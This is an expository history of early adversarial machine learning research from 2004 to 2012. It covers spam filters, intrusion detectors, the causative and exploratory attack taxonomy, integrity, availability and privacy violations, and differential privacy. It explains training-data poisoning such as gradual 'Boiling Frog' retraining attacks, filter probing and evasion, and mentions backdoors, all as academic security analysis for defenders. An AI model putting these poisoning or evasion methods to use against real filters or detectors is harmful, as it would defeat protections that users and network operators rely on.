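# Early frameworks for the security of machine learning, 2004 to 2012

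## Why learning systems needed a security framework of their own

Adversarial machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data when someone is trying to make them fail. Its first general frameworks appeared between 2004 and 2012. The researchers who developed them, several of whom worked at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly studied spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in). They wanted to know which attacks on such programs were possible, how much harm each could do, and how a defender could respond.

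Security engineers already protected ordinary software by listing the classes of attack, testing the system against each one, strengthening it, and repeating the process. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) applied that routine to learning systems. These systems have an unusual weak point because they get their rules from example data rather than from a programmer, and an attacker may be able to write some of the examples.

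### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, and a learner is a system that derives the rule from examples. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a learner simple enough to follow by hand. Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. These messages are the training data, and the mark "spam" or "not spam" on each is its label. A program split every message, including its headers, into tokens, which are roughly words, and counted how often each token occurred in each set of messages. The tokens are the features, the measured properties on which the classifier bases its decision.

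The program then gave each token a spam probability. It divided the token's count in the spam pile by the number of spam messages. It did the same for the legitimate pile, but doubled the count first to bias the filter towards letting mail through. The probability was the spam figure divided by the sum of the two figures, so a token that appeared 40 times in 4,000 spams and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate messages got 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. The program ignored rare tokens and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

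When a new message arrived, the filter picked out the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lay farthest from 0.5 and combined them by Bayes' rule:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

In Graham's mail, a message containing the word "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 99% probability. A message with both words and no other evidence would score 99.97%, and the filter treated anything above 90% as spam. The filter multiplied the evidence as if each word were independent, a method closely related to naive Bayes, which was the standard choice for spam filters at the time.

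A spam filter can let spam through (a false negative) or block a legitimate message (a false positive), and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Graham found that blocking every message with the word "click" would catch 79.7% of spam but also block 1.2% of legitimate mail, or 48 of 4,000 messages. He thought most users would find losing real mail about ten times worse than receiving spam. His statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

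Error rates like these tell a user something only if they hold for mail that the learner has not trained on. A program that memorised all 8,000 messages and their labels would make no mistakes on them and would be useless on the next one to arrive. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled examples as test data. But the learner cannot train on the future, so it does the next best thing. It searches a set of candidate rules F for the one with the smallest total error on the training examples:

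f* = the f in F that minimises Σ loss(f(x), y)

Here x is a message, y is its true label, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. Doing well on this sum is a reason to expect good results later only if future data follow the same distribution as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call this assumption stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* For mail, it means that the various kinds of message, and the words in them, keep appearing at about the same rates as before.

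### An opponent who adapts

Even without attackers, the distribution of email changes over time as people change jobs and take up new subjects. Learning researchers call this concept drift, and by 2004 they had methods for handling it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods let the source of the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself. Spam is harder to handle because spammers change their messages in response to the filter, in whichever direction it handles worst, so deploying a good filter makes its training data out of date.

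Graham expected spammers to adapt and thought that learning would solve the problem. A statistical filter can retrain on each new trick, whereas someone has to rewrite a hand-written rule. A year later, the evidence seemed to support this. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that spammers had begun to disguise their words and pad their messages with harmless text, and that neither trick was working. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and the disguised "V1agra" 0.9998, because nobody writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. Padding failed because most words picked at random from a dictionary had never occurred in Graham's mail, so they counted neither for nor against the message.

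The optimism did not last. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, looked back on several years of work against spam and described a decline into "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors", which the developers of statistical filters thought they had escaped.

One weakness in the early argument was already visible in 2002, in a spam that had slipped past Graham's filter. It happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", names of programming languages that Graham's correspondents used all the time, and each carried a spam probability of 0.01. Padding spam with the right words could therefore work very well, but the spammers of 2003 didn't know which words those were.

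The other weakness is retraining. Graham proposed adding every message a user deletes as spam to the spam collection used in the next round of counting. Spammers write those messages, so they write part of the training data. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that continual updating helps a learner adapt to change but also gives an adversary a chance to steer that change, perhaps so gradually that nobody notices.

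An attacker can break the assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution, either by altering the inputs given to the trained model or by altering the examples it learns from. Barreno and colleagues called the analysis of learning when this assumption fails "the crux of the secure learning problem".

### From malicious errors to a taxonomy of attacks

Theorists had studied part of the problem, learning from corrupted training data, long before anyone had a spam filter to defend. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it produces a rule whose error rate is below a chosen figure ε, whatever the distribution of the data. The following year Valiant extended the model to allow some of the training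 examples to be wrong. Kearns and Li studied that variant in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)* (1988) and published the full version, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, in 1993.

In their model, each time the learner asks for an example there is a fixed probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and may hand over anything at all. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any learning problem of interest no algorithm can reach error ε unless

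β < ε / (1 + ε)

A learner can reach 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1) only if the adversary controls less than about 9% of the examples. More computing time or data does not raise this limit.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. In world A, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. In world B, the reverse is true. In each world, whichever of the two is spam makes up a share ε of all spam. If A is the true world, the adversary adds invoices to the examples labelled spam, which then contain newsletters at a rate of (1 − β)ε and invoices at a rate of β. If B is the true world, the adversary adds newsletters instead, and the two rates are swapped. When β = (1 − β)ε, or equivalently β = ε/(1 + ε), the examples labelled spam look identical in both worlds. The adversary can make the examples labelled legitimate match in the same way. The learner can then only guess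 which world is the true one, and a wrong guess gives it an error of at least ε.

Random mistakes do far less harm. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown that some learning problems remain solvable when labels flip at random at rates close to one half. The gap between those two limits is probably the best early argument for treating an opponent differently from random noise. Kearns and Li, though, wrote about a teacher who is occasionally wrong and unreliable communication equipment, not security. They introduced an adversary to avoid assuming anything about the form of the errors. Learning theorists still build on the model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) places it at the start of a family of noise models.

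The theorem leaves out much of what an attacker might do. The adversary can tamper only with the training data, and the trained rule is then applied to data the adversary hasn't altered. The error rate ε is also an average over the whole distribution, so it doesn't show which inputs the rule gets wrong. For that reason, *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) groups Kearns and Li with work on adversaries who want only to raise the overall error rate. Barreno and colleagues classified the result under both narrowly aimed and broad attacks, but the 2022 classification fits the theorem better.

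Dalvi and colleagues instead assumed that the training data was clean and that the adversary altered the messages sent to the trained filter. They described this as a game. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses something with every change, because a message altered too much no longer sells anything. The spammer can therefore calculate the best move, which is to find the changes that bring the message just under the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and make them if that loss is less than the message is worth.

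The filter can run the same calculation in reverse. Faced with a message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that a rational spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would change into x′

A message that only just passes as innocent therefore becomes suspicious, because a spammer trying to save effort would stop altering a message as soon as it passed.

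The experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, with a penalty of one unit per word, and knew exactly which words made the filter more likely to classify a message as legitimate. The figures below assume that the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam.

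| Filter and attack | Spams missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms swapped in | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms swapped in | 164 | 1 |

Padding had failed against Graham's filter in 2003, but in the second row it defeated a filter of the same general type every time because the attacker's knowledge had changed.

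The third row needs more caution because the adversary-aware filter knew the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer was still trying to beat the old filter, unaware that it had been replaced. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, the adversary-aware filter kept its lead over plain naive Bayes, but in the word-adding game its results kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. After the spammer dropped them, they counted as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to adding them.

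Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. They instead modeled an attacker who learns about the filter by sending it messages and seeing how it classifies them.

By 2005 there was a theory of corrupted training data and a theory of disguised inputs, but little connected them. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno and four colleagues at Berkeley, brought both into one scheme. They used an intrusion detector as their example and asked broadly what an adversary might do to it. They offered a taxonomy of attacks, a list of possible defences that they called speculative, and a mathematical analysis of one attack on a deliberately simple learner.

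Four of the five developed the scheme further in *The security of machine learning*, submitted in 2008 and published in 2010. Barreno and colleagues modeled the contest between attacker and defender as a formal game, used the taxonomy to sort attacks other researchers had published, and tested their own attacks on SpamBayes, a working spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which grew out of a workshop talk, presented the subject as an emerging field of that name. It also added the theft of confidential information to the kinds of harm the taxonomy covers.

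The 2006 version places an attack by means of three questions:

- When does the attacker act: during training, or only on a model that is already trained?
- What breaks: does harmful input get through, or do errors pile up until the system is unusable?
- How narrowly does the attack aim: at one input or a few, or at anything in a broad class?

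## Attacks on training and attacks on a trained model

Barreno and colleagues call an attack causative if the attacker influences the training data, and exploratory if the attacker targets an already trained model without influencing its training. The distinction depends on what the attacker can do, so two attackers with the same aim can fall into different categories.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated both kinds of attack with a spammer who wants to get the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that counts words. In the causative attack, the spammer first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter ignores word order, so it treats the two texts as identical. Training on the harmless one as legitimate mail therefore makes the filter more likely to let the advertisement through. This works only if the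 filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is harder when the advertisement contains words such as "Viagra" that strongly indicate spam. In the exploratory attack, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged and disguises the advertisement, for instance by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms.

Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considered causative attacks the more fundamental kind of attack on learning. They make a system learn the wrong rule, so they work only on systems that learn, while exploratory attacks such as disguised input can also defeat a hand-written filter. Barreno still included exploratory attacks in the subject because learned rules have regularities that an attacker may be able to exploit.

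### The two games

The 2010 version turns each kind of attack into a game between a defender and an attacker. It uses the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | A message and its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) |
| H | The learning procedure, which turns a set of labelled messages into a classifier |
| f | The classifier that H produces |
| P_T, P_E | The distributions from which the training messages and the later messages come |
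| X, E | The training set and the evaluation set, drawn from P_T and P_E |
| A_T, A_E | The attacker's procedures for producing P_T and P_E |
| C(x, f(x), y) | The cost to the defender when the classifier gives message x the label f(x) and the true label is y |

"Evaluation" here covers everything the classifier judges after training, including live mail. The exploratory game runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses H.
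2. The attacker chooses A_E.
3. Both choices take effect:
   - Take a training distribution P_T that the attacker does not control.
   - Draw the training set X from P_T.
   - Train the classifier: f = H(X).
   - Run the attacker's procedure: P_E = A_E(X, f).
   - Draw the evaluation set E from P_E.
   - Add up the cost: Σ C(x, f(x), y) over every (x, y) in E.

In the causative game, the attacker chooses A_T as well as A_E at step 2, and A_T produces the training distribution at the start of step 3. The rest is the same as in the exploratory game.

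For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker gains roughly what the defender loses. What the attacker wants to break and how narrowly the attack is aimed affect the game only through the cost function C. For example, if the attacker cares about a single message, C assigns high costs only to that message.

The order of events favours the attacker. The attacker chooses the procedure A_E before training, but it runs afterwards with X and f as inputs, so it can respond to the exact classifier the defender trained. Dalvi and colleagues had instead let the defender anticipate the spammer's strategy. Real attackers vary in how much of X and f they can see, and complete knowledge is the worst case for the defender.

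The attacker knows the learning procedure, but A_T cannot take the trained classifier as an input because the attacker has to prepare the training data before the classifier exists. Huang and colleagues merged the two games into one in 2011 and noted that an adaptive procedure is unnecessary when the learner trains once on a single batch. It becomes relevant when the data change over time and the learner retrains.

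### A small filter in both games

Suppose a filter counts the suspicious words in each message. Its learning procedure H sets a cut-off halfway between the average counts for legitimate mail and spam, and the filter blocks every message whose count is above the cut-off. The training set has three legitimate messages, with 1, 2 and 3 suspicious words, and three spam messages, with 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the cut-off is 5.

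A spammer wants to deliver two advertisements, one with 7 suspicious words and one with 9. Each spam that gets through adds 1 to the defender's loss. In both games, the spammer's A_E is to remove suspicious words until the message just passes.

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's choice | H: cut-off halfway between the averages | The same |
| Attacker's choice | A_E: trim each spam until it passes | The same A_E, and A_T: add one spam with 32 suspicious words to the training data |
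| Spam in the training set | 7, 8, 9 (average 8) | 7, 8, 9, 32 (average 14) |
| Resulting classifier | Blocks counts above 5 | Blocks counts above 8 |
| Spam the attacker sends | 5 and 5 | 7 and 8 |
| Cost to the defender | 2 | 2 |

The totals are equal, but the spammer in the exploratory game had to remove six words, while the spammer in the causative game had to remove only one. The second spammer's advertisements therefore keep nearly all of their sales pitch. C depends on the message x as well as on the labels, so a more detailed cost function could account for this difference.

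The planted message in this example is correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels by hand would not have exposed it. The defender's only protection in the game is the choice of H. If H had used medians instead of averages, the median spam count would have risen from 8 to 8.5 and the cut-off from 5 to 5.25, and the planted message would not have helped the spammer.

Some causative attacks work only if the attacker controls both the training data and what the trained model sees later. Barreno and colleagues describe one that James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song devised against Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise malicious code from samples. The attacker adds an irrelevant feature to every malicious sample in the training data, so the program learns that malicious code always has this feature. The attacker then releases the code without it. Attackers also use both stages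 for backdoors, which they plant in training and trigger later. In other cases the attacker controls only the training data. In the Berkeley group's attacks on SpamBayes, for example, the attacker trains the filter to block a victim's legitimate mail but does not write that mail.

Dividing learning into two stages is a simplification, and a doctoral thesis by Nelson, another member of the Berkeley group, separated it into more phases (*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, 2010). Nelson imagined a spam filter that measures properties such as the length of the subject line, keeps the ten features most common in spam, and trains a naive Bayes classifier on them. An attacker could write spam that matches normal mail on every property the filter measures, send spam full of misleading features to influence which ten the filter keeps, or look for messages that a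 naive Bayes classifier cannot separate correctly whatever its training data. In the two-way division, the second attack is causative because it works through the training data, and the other two are exploratory.

### Why evasion and probing share a category

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information about the state of the learner, by probing it or by analysing it offline. By 2010 the definition had shifted to attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". In 2011, Huang and colleagues kept the earlier wording about discovering information, but also described the exploratory attacker more broadly, as someone who cannot influence the trained classifier but can send it new inputs and perhaps observe its decisions. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from 2012, describes the category simply as exploitation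 of the classifier.

In the exploratory game, probing and evasion are two parts of the procedure A_E. The procedure needs information about f, which the attacker can get by sending messages to the classifier and seeing what happens to them. Barreno and colleagues call this a probing attack. The attacker then uses the results to construct the messages in E, and only those messages count towards the cost.

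A spammer might know that the word-counting filter accepts a message with no suspicious words and rejects one with 16. If the spammer also knows that the filter uses a single cut-off, four test messages are enough to find it. The message with 8 suspicious words bounces, the one with 4 arrives, the one with 6 bounces and the one with 5 arrives, so the filter allows at most 5. A spammer who didn't know what kind of rule the filter used might have to try all fifteen counts between 0 and 16. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues made the general point that the number of probes could grow in proportion to the size of the space of possible inputs if the attacker doesn't know the type of boundary, whereas an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes.

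At a spam conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming had described an attack that combined the two activities. The attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the original filter, then uses the second to find words that will get spam past the original.

Probing needs feedback, such as a bounced email or an image that loads from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message. Evasion is possible without probing if the attacker already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm to work out which messages will pass. Cutting off feedback therefore hinders exploratory attackers who rely on probing but does little against those who already have this knowledge.

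The 2010 game does not represent probing for information well. Its cost sum counts only classification errors, so an attacker who learns how the filter works, or what its training mail contained, and then stops has gained nothing by that measure. The 2010 paper discussed such leaks as a research direction, and Huang and colleagues later added them to the taxonomy as a separate class, privacy violations. Probing for secrets and evading a filter remain in one category because neither changes the training data, so the category indicates what access the attacker has but little about how the attacker uses it.

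### When the model retrains on what it sees

In each game, the learner trains the classifier once, but many spam filters and intrusion detectors retrain regularly. A diagram in Barreno's thesis shows this retraining, in which the learner merges the evaluation data E into the training data X and produces a new classifier from both. A message that the attacker wrote to get past the current filter therefore becomes part of the training data for the next one.

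A message's effect on the filter depends on the label it receives. Suppose the spammer sends six messages, each with 5 suspicious words, and the original word-counting filter delivers them all. If the users report every one as spam, the average count for spam falls from 8 to 6 and the cut-off drops from 5 to 4. The spammer now has to remove more words, but the filter will also block a legitimate message with 5 suspicious words that it used to deliver. If nobody reports them and the filter counts delivered mail as legitimate, the average for legitimate mail rises from 2 to 4 and the cut-off goes up to 6. In this second case, the same messages have poisoned the filter, perhaps without the spammer meaning to.

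Real labels are likely to fall somewhere in between. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the model influences which data people check. Users notice spam in their inbox and may correct the label, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. The previous model also often selects or labels some of the training data for the next one. Many rounds of retraining can then turn a weak attack into a strong one.

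In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues analysed an attack on the training of a detector that represents each network event as a point in space and accepts any point within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. To keep out arbitrary data, the detector retrains only on points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion outside this boundary. To do this, the attacker places harmless points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the intrusion. The detector accepts them and retrains, which moves the average, and the boundary with it, slightly towards the intrusion. After enough rounds, the intrusion falls inside the boundary.

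Barreno and colleagues classified this as a causative attack, and its purpose is clearly to influence training. But the attacker doesn't need access to a training database. At each step, the attacker sends the current detector something it will accept, as an exploratory attacker would. Training only on accepted data limits how far each step can go, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to take many small steps.

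Huang and colleagues reported experiments with a similar approach, which they called Boiling Frog poisoning, against a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network. Each week the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding everything it had flagged. The attacker wanted to hide a later denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic. To do this, the attacker added junk traffic along the chosen route, increasing the amount by between 1% and 15% each week. At growth rates of 5% and 15%, the detector missed significantly more denial-of-service attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do as much damage but were harder to notice. In his account of the experiments, Nelson adds that the detector caught a significant amount of the junk only in the first weeks of the fastest schedule. After that, the detector was too contaminated to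 recognise the junk.

A learner that keeps more of its old data is harder for an attacker to shift. In the word-counting example, suppose the unreported spam has raised the cut-off to 6 and the spammer then sends six messages with 6 suspicious words each. The cut-off rises only to 6.4, because the earlier messages still count. Nelson found the same effect in the detector from the 2006 paper. If the detector never discards data, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. Nelson considered this policy unrealistic because a detector with that much accumulated data also becomes slow to adapt to ordinary changes in traffic, and thought it equally unrealistic to assume that the attacker supplies all the data once the attack begins.

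A detector can stay adaptable by training only on the n most recent points. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, gives the update rule for a detector of this kind:

c′ = c + (x − xᵢ) / n

The centre moves from c to c′ when the new point x replaces an old point xᵢ. Each new point has a weight of 1/n however long the detector has been running, so the attacker's influence doesn't fade as data accumulate. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, found that poisoning such detectors is feasible if nothing else constrains the attacker, but that they could put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain under suitable outside constraints. The conditions they studied included caps on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the rate of false alarms.

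### Repeated games

In a short passage of the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues let the exploratory or causative game run several times. Each player tries to minimise total cost over all the rounds and knows everything that happened in earlier ones. Barreno had suggested in 2008 that a single game suits an attacker with a short-term goal, such as getting one message through, while a repeated game suits one who wants to keep getting messages through. Neither work solves the repeated version of either game.

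They instead offer a different game, borrowed from research on online prediction, which Nelson describes most fully. The defender has M classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions. In each of K rounds, the defender updates the rule for combining them, for example by giving more weight to experts that have done well. The attacker then chooses a distribution, and a message is drawn from it. Each expert predicts a label, the defender combines these predictions into one, and then the defender learns the true label.

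The defender's performance in this game is measured by regret, which compares the combined prediction with each expert's own. If L is the loss from a wrong answer, ŷₖ the combined prediction in round k, ŷₖ,ₘ the prediction of expert m and yₖ the true label, then the regret towards expert m over the whole game is

R(m) = Σ [L(ŷₖ, yₖ) − L(ŷₖ,ₘ, yₖ)], summed over rounds 1 to K

The largest R(m), the regret towards the best expert, is the most important value. If the best of several filters makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 messages and the combination makes 32, the regret is 12, or 0.012 per message. Some variants of the game have combining rules whose average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the attacker changes strategy every round. The defender then does almost as well as the best expert without having known in advance which one it would be. An attacker needs an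 attack that works against all of the experts, and the defender can add a new expert whenever someone discovers a successful attack.

This guarantee is only relative, so if every expert fails against the same attack, the combination can have no regret and still let everything through. In the game, the learner also sees the true label after every round, whereas a mail filter does not, because its users correct only some of its mistakes.

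In the single games, the training distribution P_T and the evaluation distribution P_E are separate, and the attacker may control one or both. In the game with experts, each round uses one distribution for both training and evaluation, so a single choice by the attacker affects both the current prediction and what the defender learns. Barreno and colleagues present the method as a defence against causative attacks, but their formalism for it does not separate attacks on training from attacks on a trained model.

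The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks still holds if it is applied to one version of a model at a time. A disguised spam message is an exploratory attack on the filter that classifies it, and it becomes a causative attack on the next filter if that filter trains on it. The categories remain separate for a model that nobody retrains, or one that trains only on data from sources the attacker can't reach. They overlap more as retraining becomes more frequent and less selective. If attackers are classified strictly by what they are able to do, anyone who can send mail to a filter that learns from all incoming mail is a potential causative attacker.

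The two categories still correspond to different decisions for the defender, who can restrict what outsiders learn about f and separately control what enters X. Waiting for reliable labels before retraining partly separates the two stages again, but it makes the filter adapt more slowly. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether game theory could suggest a strategy for secure retraining, and five years later Huang and colleagues still described the problem as open.

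## What an attack breaks: integrity, availability and privacy

Computer security traditionally has three goals, which US federal law defines in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2011). Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who can see information, integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. An intruder who reads a hospital patient's file violates confidentiality, one who changes the blood type recorded in the file violates integrity, and one who takes the hospital's server offline violates availability.

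In 2006 Barreno and colleagues adopted the terms integrity and availability, but not confidentiality, and redefined both by the errors a classifier makes. In their scheme, an integrity attack makes the classifier accept harmful inputs as harmless, producing false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

The link to the older meanings is indirect. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues described the integrity goal as keeping attackers away from a system's assets, and the availability goal as keeping them from interfering with normal operation. An intruder who gets past a detector might alter files, which is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense, but might instead copy the files or crash the server. All three cases are integrity violations in the taxonomy, because it classifies attacks by the detector's mistake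 rather than by what the intruder does next. Conversely, poisoning a filter so that it blocks real mail is an availability attack in the taxonomy, although a security engineer would normally call tampering with the filter a loss of integrity.

### The two attacks in numbers

Suppose a filter handles 10,000 messages, 4,000 spam and 6,000 legitimate. The table shows its results on an ordinary day and after each kind of attack. Spam is the positive class, so a blocked spam message is a true positive.

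| | No attack | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked (true positives) | 3,900 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| Spam delivered (false negatives) | 100 | 2,100 | 100 |
| Legitimate mail delivered (true negatives) | 5,994 | 5,994 | 3,994 |
| Legitimate mail blocked (false positives) | 6 | 6 | 2,006 |
| Share classified correctly | 98.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |

Overall accuracy falls by the same amount in both attacks, so a defender can't use it to tell which one has happened. After the integrity attack, about a quarter of the user's inbox is spam, but nearly all the real mail still arrives. After the availability attack, a third of the real mail is missing. If losing a real message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam, as Graham estimated, the total harm is 2,160 units after the integrity attack and 20,160 after the availability attack.

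A spammer may still have reason to choose the availability attack. Huang and colleagues pointed out that a user who loses a lot of legitimate mail is likely to turn the filter off, and would then see all 4,000 spams. The spammer would get the same result as from a very successful integrity attack, even though the attack works by causing false positives.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The 2006 definitions overlap. An attack that gets 3,900 of the 4,000 spams through arguably makes the filter useless, so it violates both integrity and availability. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had narrowed availability attacks to those that cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues used both versions in 2011. They counted both kinds of error in their list of categories but mentioned only blocked harmless inputs when explaining it.

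A single blocked message is also hard to classify. In the example above, one more false positive would raise the count from 6 to 7, and the filter would still be usable. But the message might be a bid for a contract, blocked because a rival had poisoned the filter. The 2006 paper allowed for attacks that make a system unusable for one person or service. The 2010 paper went further and listed, as an availability attack, training a filter to block one particular message. This classification departs from the "so many errors" wording but agrees with the legal definition, since the recipient has lost timely access to that information. It seems the better reading, because the harm depends on which messages the filter blocks as well as how many.

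Some availability attacks involve no classification errors. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign. Bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. None of these replies is spam, so a filter that delivers them all has made no mistake. Barreno and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could send many messages with images to a filter that analyses images slowly, delaying or even blocking mail. Both attacks deny people access to their mail, but neither would show up in a count of false positives.

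The mapping also assumes only two classes, but SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure". Barreno and colleagues justified using two classes by arguing that most systems make one fundamental distinction, in this case between mail the user will see and mail the user never will. They counted "unsure" as mail the user sees. Under that definition, an attack that moved all 6,000 legitimate messages into an "unsure" folder would cause no false positives, even if the user rarely opened the folder.

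The terms "false negative" and "false positive" fit less well when a classifier has more than two classes. A classifier that distinguishes ten kinds of road sign can make 90 different confusions, since it can mistake each kind for any of the other nine. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit is dangerous, but neither sign is the "harmful" class, so the error is neither a false negative nor a false positive in the taxonomy's sense. A defender would have to decide which confusions matter and whom each one harms.

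Even with two classes, the link between integrity and false negatives depends on which class is called positive. Barreno and colleagues called the malicious class positive, which is natural for a detector. For a fingerprint lock, it is more natural to call a match positive. Admitting a stranger is then a false positive, and locking out the owner is a false negative. The errors that cause the corresponding harms in a spam filter have the opposite names.

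An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly avoids this problem by defining the violations by their effect on people. In its example, an attacker poisons a model so that it gives large loans or discounts to people like the attacker. A false prediction that benefits the attacker violates integrity, and one that hurts others violates availability. These definitions work whether the positive class is "will repay" or "will default", but they can't separate the two violations when an attacker gains by hurting someone else, as the rival bidder does. It is safer to say that an integrity violation makes the system accept something it should refuse, and an availability violation makes it refuse something it should accept. This wording covers filters, locks and loans, but not road signs.

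### Why privacy joined the taxonomy

Huang and colleagues added a third class, privacy violations, in 2011. In these attacks, the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. The paper discussed them separately because they differ in kind from integrity and availability violations. The filter in the table could reveal its users' secrets without any change to the numbers in the "No attack" column.

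With this addition, the taxonomy had a counterpart for each of the three traditional security goals. NIST, the US standards institute, now lists misuse as a fourth category for generative models. Privacy matches confidentiality only loosely, however. The legal definition of confidentiality also includes proprietary information, so it would cover a competitor who copied a company's model without learning anything about its users. The taxonomy's 2011 wording fits that case less well.

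A model can reveal information about its training data because its rules come from that data. Anyone who could read the word table of Graham's filter would learn from the low scores of "perl" and "python" that his private mail was often about programming. Summary statistics can also reveal private information. If a firm of ten people publishes an average salary of $50,000, then publishes an average of $48,000 after one person leaves, anyone can calculate that this person earned $68,000 (10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000).

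Privacy attacks can be exploratory, when the attacker probes a released model for information about its training data, or causative, when the attacker plants training examples that make the model reveal something about the other examples.

### Differential privacy

Huang and colleagues used differential privacy, a definition of privacy that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what is released. Earlier definitions had mostly set rules for the form of the published data.

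Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in a single row, and let M be a randomised procedure that takes a database and releases a result, such as an average or a trained classifier. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every possible result t,

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

The logarithm is natural, and the probabilities come from the randomness in M. Equivalently, changing one row can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

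Suppose an attacker knows every row except Alice's and thinks her row is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If ε = 0.1, one result can change these odds by a factor of at most 1.105, so the attacker can become at most 52.5% confident of either answer. If ε = 2, the factor is 7.39 and the limit rises to 88%.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the result. Suppose the owner of a database that records a yes or no for each of 1,000 people wants to publish the share who said yes. Changing one person's answer moves the share by at most 0.001. This maximum change is called the sensitivity. The owner adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.01, so the published share will be off by one percentage point on average. With 100,000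 people and the same ε, the average error is only a hundredth of a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea against a very strong attacker, who knows all but one row of the database and has unlimited computing power. The attacker simulates how M would respond for each possible value of the missing row, then queries the real M and looks for the value whose simulated responses match best. When ε is small enough, the simulated distributions are so similar that the attacker can't distinguish them with a limited number of queries. The protection also holds if the attacker wrote all the other rows, so it covers causative attacks.

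Noise makes the results less accurate, but a database that answers too accurately can't be private. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct almost all of a database of n yes-or-no entries if the noise in its answers to counting questions grows more slowly than √n.

### A private support vector machine

The Berkeley group's own example was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest possible gap between two classes. The simplest SVM gives each feature a weight, adds up an input's weighted features and classifies the input by the sign of the total. In *Learning in a Large Function Space*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) made the SVM private by training it as usual and adding Laplace noise to every weight before releasing the classifier.

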